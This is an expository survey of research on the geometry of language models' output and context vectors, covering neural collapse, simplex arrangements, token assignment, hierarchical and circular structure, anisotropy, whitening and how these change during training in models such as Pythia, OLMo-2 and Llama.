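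With two categories of n₁ and n₂ tokens, whose average output vectors are m₁ and m₂, only the difference m₁ − m₂ affects which category the model predicts. The weight decay penalty for a given difference is smallest when n₁m₁ = −n₂m₂, which means that all the output vectors average to zero. Weight decay always favours a zero average, because shifting all the vectors together does not change the predictions. The smaller category must then be further from zero to balance the larger one. If one category contains 20 articles and pronouns and the other 2,000 nouns, the first has an average vector 100 times as long as the second, regardless of their frequencies.

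For three or more categories, frequency has some influence on the lengths of the average vectors, but the number of tokens in each category usually determines their order. In one of Abrahao's examples, three categories make up 50%, 30% and 20% of text and have token counts in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Their average vectors have lengths 1.08, 1.42 and 1.89, so the most frequent category has the shortest. This is consistent with the earlier prediction that frequent tokens have longer output vectors, because that prediction compares single tokens, not categories. The derivation assumes that context does not affect which token is chosen within a category, but Abrahao's measurements show that it does.

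In the four trained models, categories with more tokens had shorter average output vectors in all 24 combinations of model, token coverage and number of categories. This remained true after controlling for frequency, whose own effect was positive in some cases and negative in others. The lengths fell much more slowly with category size than the two-category formula predicts.

Weight decay may not be the cause. The average of a large group of vectors tends to be short because the differences among them cancel, and controlling for frequency does not remove this effect. Abrahao notes that separating weight decay from other effects of the optimiser would require models trained without weight decay.

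### How the shares change during training

Abrahao followed the shares over time using published copies of the Pythia and OLMo-2 models from many stages of training. In the Pythia models, the share of variance among categories began at about 3% and rose sharply between training steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Of the other two, Pythia-1B ended at 4.6% and Pythia-6.9B recovered only slightly.

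The share within tokens moved the other way, falling to 66–68% at the time of the early peak and later rising above 83% while the models' predictions kept improving. Each token's context vectors therefore gathered early in training and then spread out again, whereas the features of a class in an image classifier continue to gather late in training.

Abrahao fixed four criteria in advance and repeated the analysis on an OLMo-2 model with one billion parameters. The share among categories was 0.2% before training, 20.1% after about one billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The results met three of the criteria. The fourth required a standard measure of collapse to worsen by a factor of 1.3 from its early best value, but it worsened by a factor of 1.21.

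The method could exaggerate the late recovery, because Abrahao defined the categories from each model's final state, and later copies resemble that state more. But categories based on parts of speech, which do not depend on the model, gave the same pattern in OLMo-2, with a peak of 12.8%, a low of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%.

Models trained on the artificial languages of Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis showed the same early rise, but their shared structure then faded without recovering. Abrahao attributes the language models' recovery to the fact that categories remain useful for predicting ambiguous text. The artificial languages had one correct label for every input, and the models trained on them saw the same few examples thousands of times. Either difference could explain the lack of recovery, and no experiment has yet varied the two separately.

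## Which tokens end up close together?

In a regular simplex, it makes no difference which class gets which vector, because every pair is equally far apart. Once V exceeds d + 1, some pairs have to be closer than others, and the model's quality can depend on which tokens those are. Jiang and colleagues call choosing which token gets which vector the assignment problem. The theory of softmax codes does not solve it, because a code's smallest margin is the same for every assignment.

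### Four classes on a square

Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two feature dimensions on four classes from CIFAR10: automobile, cat, dog and truck. The softmax code is a square. Ignoring rotations and reflections, the classes can be assigned to its corners in three ways, depending on which class is opposite cat. Cat and dog ended up next to each other in all five training runs. This is weak evidence by itself, since two of the three assignments place them next to each other, and five random assignments would all do so about 13% of the time.

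For each of the three assignments, they then fixed the output vectors and trained the rest of the network. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cat and dog on opposite corners, and 91.90% and 92.13% with cat and dog as neighbours. The gap of about two points is much larger than the difference between the two better assignments, although each assignment has only one accuracy figure.

The unconstrained features model can't explain the gap, because all three assignments have the same minimum loss in it. The likely cause is that the network gives similar images similar features. An image that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog gets a feature vector between the two classes. If cat and dog are neighbours on the circle, both classes still score higher than the vehicles for that image, but if they are opposite, moving around the circle from one to the other passes a vehicle.

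In language, the assignment can change even the lowest possible training loss, because a context may have several correct next tokens. In the earlier example, "Paris" and "Italy" had opposite vectors on a square, so the model could not give both a probability above 1/4, and its loss in that context was at least ln 4 (1.39). Swapping the vectors of "Italy" and "France" makes "Paris" and "Italy" neighbours, and a long enough context vector halfway between them brings the loss arbitrarily close to ln 2 (0.69). But "Paris" and "France" are now opposite, so the model can no longer give both of them a probability above 1/4 in the same context. Only four of the six pairs can be neighbours on a square, and the best assignment puts tokens opposite each other if they are seldom both likely in the same context.

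### Similar contexts, similar gradients

Gradient descent tends to find such assignments because of how it updates the output vectors. Apart from the learning rate, one step changes token j's output vector by

Σ h_i (over the contexts that j followed) − Σ p_ij h_i (over all contexts),

where p_ij is the probability that the model gives to token j in context i. Early in training, all the probabilities are close to 1/V, so the second sum is nearly the same for every token. The first sum is the token's class mean times its number of occurrences. Tokens that follow similar contexts therefore move in similar directions.

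The vectors of "tea" and "coffee", for instance, both move towards the vectors of contexts such as "She poured herself a cup of". Contexts that allow only one of the words separate them. When only "tea" is right but the model also assigns probability to "coffee", the second sum pushes the vector of "coffee" away from the context's vector. Closeness therefore reflects whether words can replace one another rather than whether they mean the same. "Left" and "right" should end up close together, since they can follow many of the same contexts.

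Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derived this update and tested it on arithmetic. The model had to predict the sum of a number from 101 to 140 and two increments from 11 to 20. The output vectors of neighbouring numbers became similar. In a version where the results wrapped around from the largest number to the smallest, the output vectors formed a ring. This happened even in a linear model that could not learn the wrap-around task, so the ring must come from the statistics of the data, not from solving the task.

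Yao and Xu also trained models of the Qwen2.5 design on parts of the Pile, a large text collection. In these models, tokens that tend to follow the same tokens also tended to have similar output vectors. The similarities among the vectors for the digits 0 to 9 in the published Qwen2.5-3B model follow numerical order, as do the similarities in the digits' text statistics. That model uses one matrix for both input and output, so a token's vector also depends on which tokens come after it. They caution that the estimate may not work for every published model, because it is sensitive to the initial values and the training data.

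A token's input and output vectors can be quite different. Guha found that they are largely perpendicular in models with separate matrices for the two.

### A small matrix

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses a single matrix to describe the outcome of long training. The matrix has a row for each token and a column for each context, with 1 where the token follows the context at least once and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting each column's average gives a centred matrix, which approximates the growing part of the logits described in the last section.

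Suppose a language has four tokens and six contexts. "She fed the" allows "cat" and "dog", "He parked the" allows "car" and "truck", and each of the other contexts allows one token. The centred matrix is:

| | She fed the | He parked the | What purred was the | What barked was the | She bought a sports | He drove a fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
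| dog | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| car | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| truck | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |

A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of patterns. Each pattern combines a list of weights for the tokens with a list of weights for the contexts, and its singular value measures its strength. The token weights here are:

- (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, with strength √3, which separates animals from vehicles
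- (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, with strength 1, which separates "cat" from "dog"
- (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, with strength 1, which separates "car" from "truck"

In the theory, each coordinate of an output vector is the token's weight in one pattern times the square root of that pattern's strength, up to rotation and overall scale. This gives (0.66, 0.71, 0) for "cat", (0.66, −0.71, 0) for "dog", (−0.66, 0, 0.71) for "car" and (−0.66, 0, −0.71) for "truck". The angle between "cat" and "dog" is 94 degrees, and the angle between either animal and either vehicle is 118 degrees. Without the two shared contexts, all three patterns would be equally strong and the vectors would form a simplex, with every angle 109.5 degrees.

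A model also learns stronger patterns sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use a known result on linear networks to show that, with a squared-error loss and small initial vectors, each pattern grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its singular value, until it reaches full strength. The time a pattern takes to appear is therefore inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example, the model separates animals from vehicles in 58% of the time it needs to separate "cat" from "dog".

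Cross-entropy has no such exact solution, but a small transformer trained with it learned in a similar order. Its training sentences had the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By the 20th pass over the data it distinguished animals from plants, and it learned finer distinctions, such as whether an organism lives in water, between passes 40 and 200.

The number of contexts also affects a pattern's strength, so a model does not always learn broad distinctions first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained an image network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. The network learned to tell the two frequent classes apart first, and the two rare ones only much later. A language model might likewise learn a fine distinction between common words before a broad one between rare words.

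Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a model with fewer dimensions than patterns to keep the d strongest. They confirmed this in a small test with squared error, for which a classical theorem on low-rank approximation shows that this solution is optimal. They have not proved it for cross-entropy, and the rule does not always determine the arrangement. In two dimensions, the model can keep only two of the example's three patterns, and the two weaker ones are equally strong. Keeping either of them, or any mixture of the two, gives the same squared error. If the model keeps only one, the two animals or the two vehicles have identical vectors, and it cannot distinguish them. An even mixture puts the four tokens at the corners of a rectangle, with "cat" next to "dog". The context vector can then point toward a corner when the context allows one token, and toward the middle of a side when it allows two,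 so the cross-entropy can approach its lowest value in all six contexts.

They also looked for such structure in GPT-2 by grouping tokens by the signs of their weights in the four to six strongest patterns of the output matrix. Several groups had a recognisable meaning, though single patterns mostly did not. They judged the groups by eye, so this illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

### Hierarchies

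*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) provides a more systematic test. Nava and Wyart used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as "bird" to "animal" and "animal" to "organism". They measured how often two words appear near each other in text, relative to what their separate frequencies would predict. This co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the words.

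If the inner products of word vectors also follow the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted, the overlap of "bird" is 0.29 with "animal" (one link away), 0.08 with "fish" (two links away), and 0.007 with "flower" (four links away).

The strongest patterns in such a table separate the broadest categories. For two pairs of words with overlap a within each pair and b between pairs, the pattern that separates the pairs has strength 1 + a − 2b, and the patterns that separate the words within a pair have strength 1 − a. The broad pattern is stronger whenever a exceeds b. Nava and Wyart proved that the main splits of a full binary tree come in order from coarse to fine if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

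The proof applies to word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors only from which words occur near each other. To see whether the result extends to language models, the researchers examined the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. They subtracted the average vector and rescaled all directions to the same variance, though the results were similar without rescaling. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each root word. The main directions of the output vectors matched the predicted splits substantially better than they did when the words were randomly shuffled.

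This is good evidence that Gemma's output vectors reflect word categories, but the comparison with shuffled words is not a strict test of the explanation, because any theory in which related words have similar vectors would probably pass it. The sample also left out words with several meanings within the chosen set and words that are not single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary.

Park and colleagues had earlier found that, in Gemma, the step from a general concept's vector to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. They argued that this is useful because a model can then change "bird" to "fish" while leaving "animal" unchanged. Nava and Wyart offer a simpler explanation. The co-occurrence model produces nearly the same angles without being designed for this, so the angles do not show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

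### Circles

Words can also be similar because they refer to nearby times, not only because they share a category. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that the co-occurrence of two months depends almost entirely on the time between them. The patterns in a similarity table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves, with one cycle per year, are the strongest, and together they place the months on a circle. The researchers proved this for word vectors and saw the same circle in the internal representations of large language models, but they did not test output vectors specifically.

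The months still formed a circle in word vectors of moderate dimension when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. The use of many other words varies with the time of year, and their co-occurrence with the months is enough to put the months in order. Two tokens can therefore end up close together without ever appearing in the same sentence.

### Structure that appears and dissolves

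Similarity can also come from the inputs alone. In the artificial languages of Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, such as the one with coloured shapes, every input has one correct label. Inputs with different labels therefore share no next token that could explain their early similarity.

To follow this similarity over time, the researchers compared the inner products of all the context vectors with two ideal tables. One counts how many attributes two inputs share, and the other records only whether they have the same label. In some models, the correlation with shared attributes came close to 1 early in training, then fell while the correlation with the labels kept rising. Both correlations were highest in the largest models. These models had 64 dimensions for eight labels, more than enough for a simplex, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the early structure.

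This seems to happen because related inputs share some tokens, so changing those tokens' vectors moves all of these inputs together. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model, which only adds up the input vectors and scales the sum to length 1. They proved that, under certain conditions on the initial values, the model's first training step favours shared attributes and its loss is lowest at the simplex. Without the scaling, the early structure would persist.

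Their second language was closer to real text, with unequal category frequencies and 100 labels. The early structure weakened there too, but the context vectors had not settled into a uniform pattern after 10,000 passes over the data. A language model is even less likely to lose all of this structure, because similar contexts in real text share next tokens. This fits the partial recovery of category structure that Abrahao saw in most of the models.

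### When overlap helps

Related tokens have similar output vectors, and this similarity is a form of the overlap that earlier sections treated as interference. Whether it helps depends on how often the tokens are plausible in the same context.

Suppose two tokens have output vectors of length 1, the logit scale is 20, and the other 128,254 tokens in Llama's vocabulary have logit 0. The table shows how far the loss is above its lowest possible value with the best context vector in the plane of the two output vectors.

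| Overlap of the two tokens | Extra loss if both are equally likely | Extra loss if only one is possible |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.36 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.0019 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 0.0055 |

When two tokens are both likely, a context vector between their vectors gives both a higher logit if their vectors overlap. An overlap of 0.5 removes most of the extra loss in contexts that allow both tokens and adds almost none in the others. Even if only 1% of the relevant contexts allow both, an overlap of 0.4 gives less than half the average extra loss of an overlap of 0. At an overlap of 0.9, the tokens become noticeably harder to tell apart.

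The most uniform arrangement therefore does not necessarily predict best. If Llama's tokens formed groups of 101, with an overlap of 0.5 between any two tokens in a group, the mean squared overlap would be about 80% higher than for random vectors. The smallest one-vs-rest margin would be at most 0.71, compared with about 0.89 for random vectors, because a token would be only 0.71 from the average of the others in its group. This output layer would look worse than an untrained one by both measures, but it could predict ambiguous text better.

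An older experiment in *Fix your classifier* (2018) supports this. It used fixed input and output vectors in a small language model with about 33,000 words and 512 dimensions. Random orthogonal transforms gave poor results, although random directions are close to uniform. Fixed vectors from word2vec, which place related words close together, gave a validation perplexity of 81.2, compared with 74.1 for learned vectors. That is a difference in loss of only about 0.09, with 89% fewer parameters to train. Because the experiment changed the input and output vectors together, it does not show for which of them the similarities mattered more.

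Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied helpful overlap in the toy model of superposition. Their network compressed and reconstructed lists of the words in a passage, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction, because related words such as the band members' surnames have overlapping vectors. A negative bias usually kept the "Beatles" output at zero when those related words appeared without it.

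Overlap also allows shorter vectors. If the word lists varied in only d independent directions, the network could reconstruct them with vectors whose squared lengths add up to d. If every word had its own direction and a vector of length 1, the total would be V, the vocabulary size. Weight decay and a shortage of dimensions should therefore both favour groups of related words, and Prieto and colleagues found that they do. Groups such as verbs and proper names were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay at 800 made them distinct again.

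The networks had 50 words per dimension at the smaller size and 12.5 at the larger. Current language models have about 30 to 70 tokens per dimension and usually train with weight decay, so by this comparison their tokens should form clear groups. The comparison is loose because the toy networks reconstruct many words at once, whereas an output layer divides probability among the tokens for a single position.

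## What do measurements of trained models show?

In 2024 Wu and Papyan ran the first large test of how far language models move towards neural collapse. They trained 230 transformers on TinyStories, with hidden dimensions of 64 to 1,024, 1 to 12 layers and up to 205 million parameters. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, so even the widest models had about 29 tokens per dimension, close to the 31 of Llama 3.1 8B.

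### Collapse and loss in 230 models

Wu and Papyan computed the class mean for every token and subtracted the average of all class means from each. They then compared seven measures of collapse with the loss on held-out stories. In the table, "relative spread" is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and R² is the share of the variation in loss that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Property | Measurement | R² across all models | R² across 21 equal models | p-value for the 21 |
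|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little variability within tokens | Variance around class means, relative to the distance between them | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths | Relative spread of the logarithms of class-mean lengths | some correlation | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles | Relative spread of the cosines between class means | noisy | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Uniform spread | Relative spread of the logarithms of distances between class means scaled to length 1 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
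| Self-duality | Average cosine between output vectors and class means | negligible | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | Relative spread of those cosines | 0.69 | 0.00004 | 0.98 |
| Agreement | How often the nearest class mean belongs to the token with the highest logit | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

With more width and longer training, variability fell, the class means became more evenly spread, and agreement between the nearest-mean rule and the model's own predictions mostly rose. Stronger weight decay also helped. But the token with the nearest class mean was also the token with the highest logit in no more than about a third of predictions. One would not expect perfect agreement in language, because the nearest-mean rule ignores how common each token is.

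Larger models have both a lower loss and a different geometry, so size alone could produce these correlations. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of a two-layer model with 768 dimensions, varying only the order of the training data. They shuffled the losses among the copies 10,000 times to see how often an equally strong correlation arose by chance.

Five of the seven measures passed the usual threshold of 0.05. A safer threshold for seven tests is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and only uniform spread, self-duality and agreement pass it. The R² for variability drops from 0.92 to 0.19, so most of its relationship with loss comes from differences in size and training. The copies were small and were trained on the data only once, and a correlation among them does not establish that the geometry itself lowers the loss.

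### Self-duality and uniform duality

The average cosine between output vectors and class means rose with longer training but showed no meaningful trend with width or depth. Wu and Papyan do not establish why, but a model's predictions only loosely constrain this cosine. For example, if we double the first coordinate of every context vector and halve the first coordinate of every output vector, the angles between output vectors and class means change but every logit stays the same.

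In the unconstrained features model, the length penalties on both sets of vectors remove this freedom and favour alignment. A language model has no such penalty on its context vectors. Its last normalisation layer usually has a trainable scale for each coordinate, so training can stretch the two sets of vectors differently.

The measurement may also understate the alignment, because Wu and Papyan centred the class means but not the output vectors. Any component that all output vectors share tends to lower the measured cosine, although it does not affect predictions.

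Uniform duality did improve with width. It means that the cosine between a token's output vector and its class mean is similar for every token, whatever the average cosine is. If every output vector had a cosine of 0.3 with its class mean, uniform duality would be perfect but self-duality would be weak.

Higher dimension alone could explain much of this trend. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so random variation shrinks by a factor of four between 64 and 1,024 dimensions. In the models trained for longer, uniform duality became worse as depth increased while d stayed the same. Among the 21 copies of equal width, uniform duality had no relation to loss.

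The same objection applies to uniform spread, since the distances between random directions also become more alike as d grows. But uniform spread still had an R² of 0.49 among the copies, which all had the same dimension, so it is better evidence of a link between geometry and loss.

### The centring identity

Any K vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K−1), which Abrahao calls the centring identity. Centring alone can therefore produce an average near this value, which some researchers have taken as a sign of a simplex.

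For example, suppose two tokens have the vector (1, 0) and two others have (−1, 0). Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3. Four vectors pointing from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its vertices have the same average, but here the model cannot distinguish tokens that share a vector.

In an earlier version of the same work, Abrahao found an average cosine of about −0.10 among ten categories and interpreted it as an emerging simplex, which would have a cosine of −0.111. Random groupings of the same tokens came equally close or closer to that value.

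The identity also affects how one trend in the TinyStories models can be interpreted. Wu and Papyan found that the average cosine between centred class means fell as model size increased, reaching a plateau of about 0.001. If the centred means all had the same length, the average would be exactly −1/29,232, or about −0.00003, so the difference can only come from unequal lengths. The fall may therefore mean only that the lengths became more equal.

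Wu and Papyan measure how equal the angles are by dividing the standard deviation of the cosines by their mean, which is close to zero. This ratio rose with model size, and they suggest that overlap became concentrated in certain pairs. But a shrinking mean can raise the ratio even if the cosines become more alike.

The standard deviation of the pairwise cosine similarities is informative on its own, since it is zero for a simplex and about 1/√d for random directions in d dimensions. The largest similarities and the tokens they belong to are also informative. The natural baseline for each measurement is the same number of random vectors in the same dimension.

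### Dividing by the distance twice

The usual measure of variability for two tokens a and b is

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖²),

where μ_a is the class mean of a and σ_a² is the average squared distance of its context vectors from μ_a. To give more weight to pairs that are hard to separate, Wu and Papyan divided this by ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² once more.

The usual measure is a pure ratio, but the modified one depends on the scale of the vectors. If we double every context vector and halve every output vector, the predictions and the usual measure stay the same, but the modified measure falls by a factor of four.

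Abrahao had made the same choice in the earlier version, which reported a 145-fold improvement with size in Pythia models. Abrahao now attributes a factor of 64, the square of 4,096/512, to width alone. That factor may be too large. If each coordinate keeps its typical size, squared distances grow in proportion to width, and the factor would be 8. In any case, the improvement disappears with the usual measure, for which a higher value means less collapse. Between categories of tokens, it was 4.6 in the smallest Pythia model and 8.1 in the largest.

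The objection applies to the R² of 0.92. Wu and Papyan observed that class means move further from their centre with width and training, which lowers the modified measure even if the relative variability stays the same. If the typical size of a coordinate stays the same, increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 dimensions lowers the measure 16-fold.

In the widest and deepest TinyStories model, after ten passes over the data, the modified measure averages 0.000177 and the class means lie about 107 from their centre on average. If the two figures are in the same units and the class means are nearly perpendicular, the usual measure is roughly 4 and about 89% of the variance lies within tokens. That share would be in line with those Abrahao measured in larger models. The TinyStories results are therefore compatible with almost no collapse within tokens.

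Rare tokens also bias the average, because it gives every pair the same weight. A token that occurs only once has zero measured variance, so it looks perfectly collapsed. Abrahao left out tokens with fewer than 50 occurrences.

The measure of equal lengths also depends on scale. It divides the spread of the log lengths by their mean, which rises when all the vectors become longer. Rescaling all the vectors together does not change the other five measures.

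Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, computed the usual ratio for BERT, an older model that predicts missing words within a sentence. Over the whole vocabulary, the ratio for the same model was 0.34, 0.92 or 1.31, depending on the text. Values from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same text.

The main question was whether models that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias are more collapsed than the originals. Among 425 gender-related words, the spread of the cosines between output vectors and class means was smaller in all three adjusted models, for example 0.070 instead of 0.096. No other standard measure indicated more collapse in all three. Over the whole vocabulary, this spread increased in one of them.

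### Comparisons with structureless data

A clustering algorithm finds tight groups in almost any data, so its results need a fair comparison. When Abrahao grouped the class means of 24,000 to 26,000 tokens, the variability measure was 703 to 865 times lower than after shuffling the group labels. Random points with the same covariance but no linguistic structure gave ratios of 458 to 769, so the real groups were tighter by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75 in all the comparisons. This may understate the learned structure, since real categories help shape the covariance, which the random points share.

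Token frequency can also create apparent structure. In all 14 of Abrahao's models, the more often a category occurred, the closer its mean was to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.61. Shuffling the labels among tokens of similar frequency still gave −0.44, so most of the pattern comes from individual frequent tokens, whose class means tend to lie near the centre.

Wu and Papyan found that the class means of 15 words with several meanings, including "bank", "light" and "spring", were an average distance of 81 from the centre, compared with 107 for all tokens. Averaging over unrelated uses would bring these means closer to the centre, but so would the words' frequency. Sampling noise also widens the gap, because the class mean of a rare token rests on few contexts and can land far from the centre by chance.

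### Surveys of input vectors

The largest surveys of published models cover input vectors, which represent the tokens a model reads. Guha computed the cosines between these vectors in 45 models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as the upper limit of ordinary similarity. This limit was below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14. For example, it was 0.055 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.28 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

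Nearly all the models in the wide group are tied, meaning they use one matrix for both input and output. Guha suggests that sharing the matrix discourages nearly perpendicular vectors. Most models in the wide group also have smaller hidden dimensions, so tying may not be the only reason they fall there. Exceptions include the gpt-oss models, which are in the wide group but have separate matrices, and the largest Gemma models, which are tied but in the tight group.

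Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a second survey in *LLaCO*, a paper on generating text by gradually removing noise. In each of eight models, they compared 4,096 randomly chosen tokens with the rest of the vocabulary, without centring the vectors. The mean cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030, and 95% to 99.9% of pairs had an absolute cosine of at most 0.1.

For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between pairs of token vectors had a mean of 0.016 and a standard deviation of 0.0196. Two standard deviations above the mean is 0.055, which matches Guha's edge. Random vectors of this dimension would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.0156, so most pairs look almost random. But the average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour was 0.34, compared with about 0.07 for random vectors. Many of these close neighbours are variants of one word, such as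 "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

These numbers describe output vectors only in tied models, where the input and output vectors are the same. In models with separate matrices, Guha found that cosines among output vectors are distributed noticeably differently from cosines among input vectors, and that the distribution in tied models resembles the one for output vectors. The tight distributions of input-vector cosines in Llama 3.1 8B and similar models are therefore not evidence that their output vectors are nearly perpendicular.

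### A direction that all tokens share

In Guha's wide group, the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so the vectors all lean towards a common direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. Jia and colleagues give a simple formula for it. If a common direction accounts for a share ρ of every unit vector's squared length, then

cosine = ρ + (1 − ρ) × (cosine of the remaining parts).

If ρ is 0.5 and the remaining parts are perpendicular, every pair has a cosine of 0.5.

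A model may use nearly perpendicular directions for its tokens even when its output vectors have a high average cosine, which Guha takes as the clearest sign that it does not. The part that all the vectors share has no effect on predictions, and the parts left after removing it may be nearly perpendicular.

Anisotropy can also distort the mean squared overlap, which should fall as 1/d if the vectors are in superposition. An average cosine of 0.1 makes the mean squared overlap at least 0.01, about 40 times 1/d at 4,096 dimensions. Tests of this scaling therefore need centred vectors.

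According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word vectors have a strong common direction and a few further ones that mostly encode word frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* also compares six recent large models and finds that gpt-oss-120b is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the common direction to the optimiser. The entries of the logit gradient sum to zero, so plain gradient descent does not move the average output vector.

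Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each coordinate's movement by a running estimate of its typical gradient size, which differs from token to token. In the three-token example from the start, "time" follows the context vector h = (2, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the vectors of "time", "hill" and "the" in proportion to 0.156h, −0.114h and −0.042h, which add up to zero, so the average output vector does not move. On its first step, Adam moves every coordinate the same distance, so "time" moves along (1, 1) while "hill" and "the" both move along (−1, −1), and the average moves away from the context vector. In a real vocabulary, nearly every token is wrong in any context, so the average can drift much further.

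GPT-2 Small fits this account. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the model's output vectors tend towards the direction of their average, which is somewhat opposite to the constant vector that the last normalisation layer adds to every context vector.

How far the average output vector drifts from zero depends on the learning rate. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), it drifted far at high learning rates, and the largest logits became very large. Weight decay reduced the growth of the logits only slightly. Subtracting the average during training kept the logits small without reducing the model's expressiveness.

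When measuring cosines, it matters whether the vectors are centred before they are scaled to length 1. *Measuring Affinity* compared the output vectors' inner products with the normalisation constant before and after this scaling. The two sets of inner products were almost uncorrelated without centring, but remained strongly correlated when the vectors were centred first.

### Whitening

Centring removes only the average vector. *Compression Hacking* (2025) explains that one can also remove the few directions with the most variance, or whiten the vectors by centring them and rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance.

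Whitening can greatly change the cosines between output vectors. Suppose two output vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If whitening triples the second coordinate of every output vector, these two become (3, 3) and (3, −3), which are perpendicular. Dividing the second coordinate of every context vector by three then keeps all the logits the same. Both versions therefore give the same predictions, although gradient descent and weight decay would affect them differently.

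Whitening makes all d nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products equal, so the whitened vectors form a tight frame. This happens for any arrangement whose centred vectors span the space, just as centring fixes the average cosine. If the whitened vectors also have equal lengths, their mean squared overlap is the lowest possible for V vectors in d dimensions. A small mean squared overlap after whitening is therefore no evidence that training packed the tokens well.

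A pattern is more convincing if it appears both with and without whitening. The splits between word categories that Nava and Wyart found in Gemma's output vectors appear in both cases.

### Output vectors during training

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent measurements of output matrices. They followed every token's output vector through 32 stages of training in three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. They centred and rescaled the vectors at each stage so that growth in the average vector or the overall scale would not be mistaken for new structure.

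They then looked for directions that groups of tokens share. A single set of these directions accounted for 81% to 92% of the variance in the output vectors across training, although each vector used only about 1% to 2% of them at a time. This is consistent with the idea that the vectors of related tokens point partly in the same directions.

In Pythia, the output vectors reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, within roughly the first 1% of training. Word categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals, became recognisable in the same period. To check for these categories, He and colleagues trained simple classifiers on two-thirds of the output vectors and tested them on the rest. They also checked whether a token's frequency, spelling length or vector length could explain the results.

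Categories seem to appear earlier in the context vectors than in the output vectors. In the context vectors, Abrahao saw the share of variance among categories jump between steps 32 and 64. The two studies used different measures, but a direct test also suggests that the output layer develops later. At step 1,000 of training, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues combined the context vector from that step with the output vectors from the end of training, "are" had the higher logit.

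They also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the output layer's learning rate. With a higher rate, the output vectors developed sooner and the gap closed earlier, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once. If the result holds for larger models, a low self-duality score early in training may partly reflect a slow output layer, even when the context vectors already contain the information needed for the prediction.
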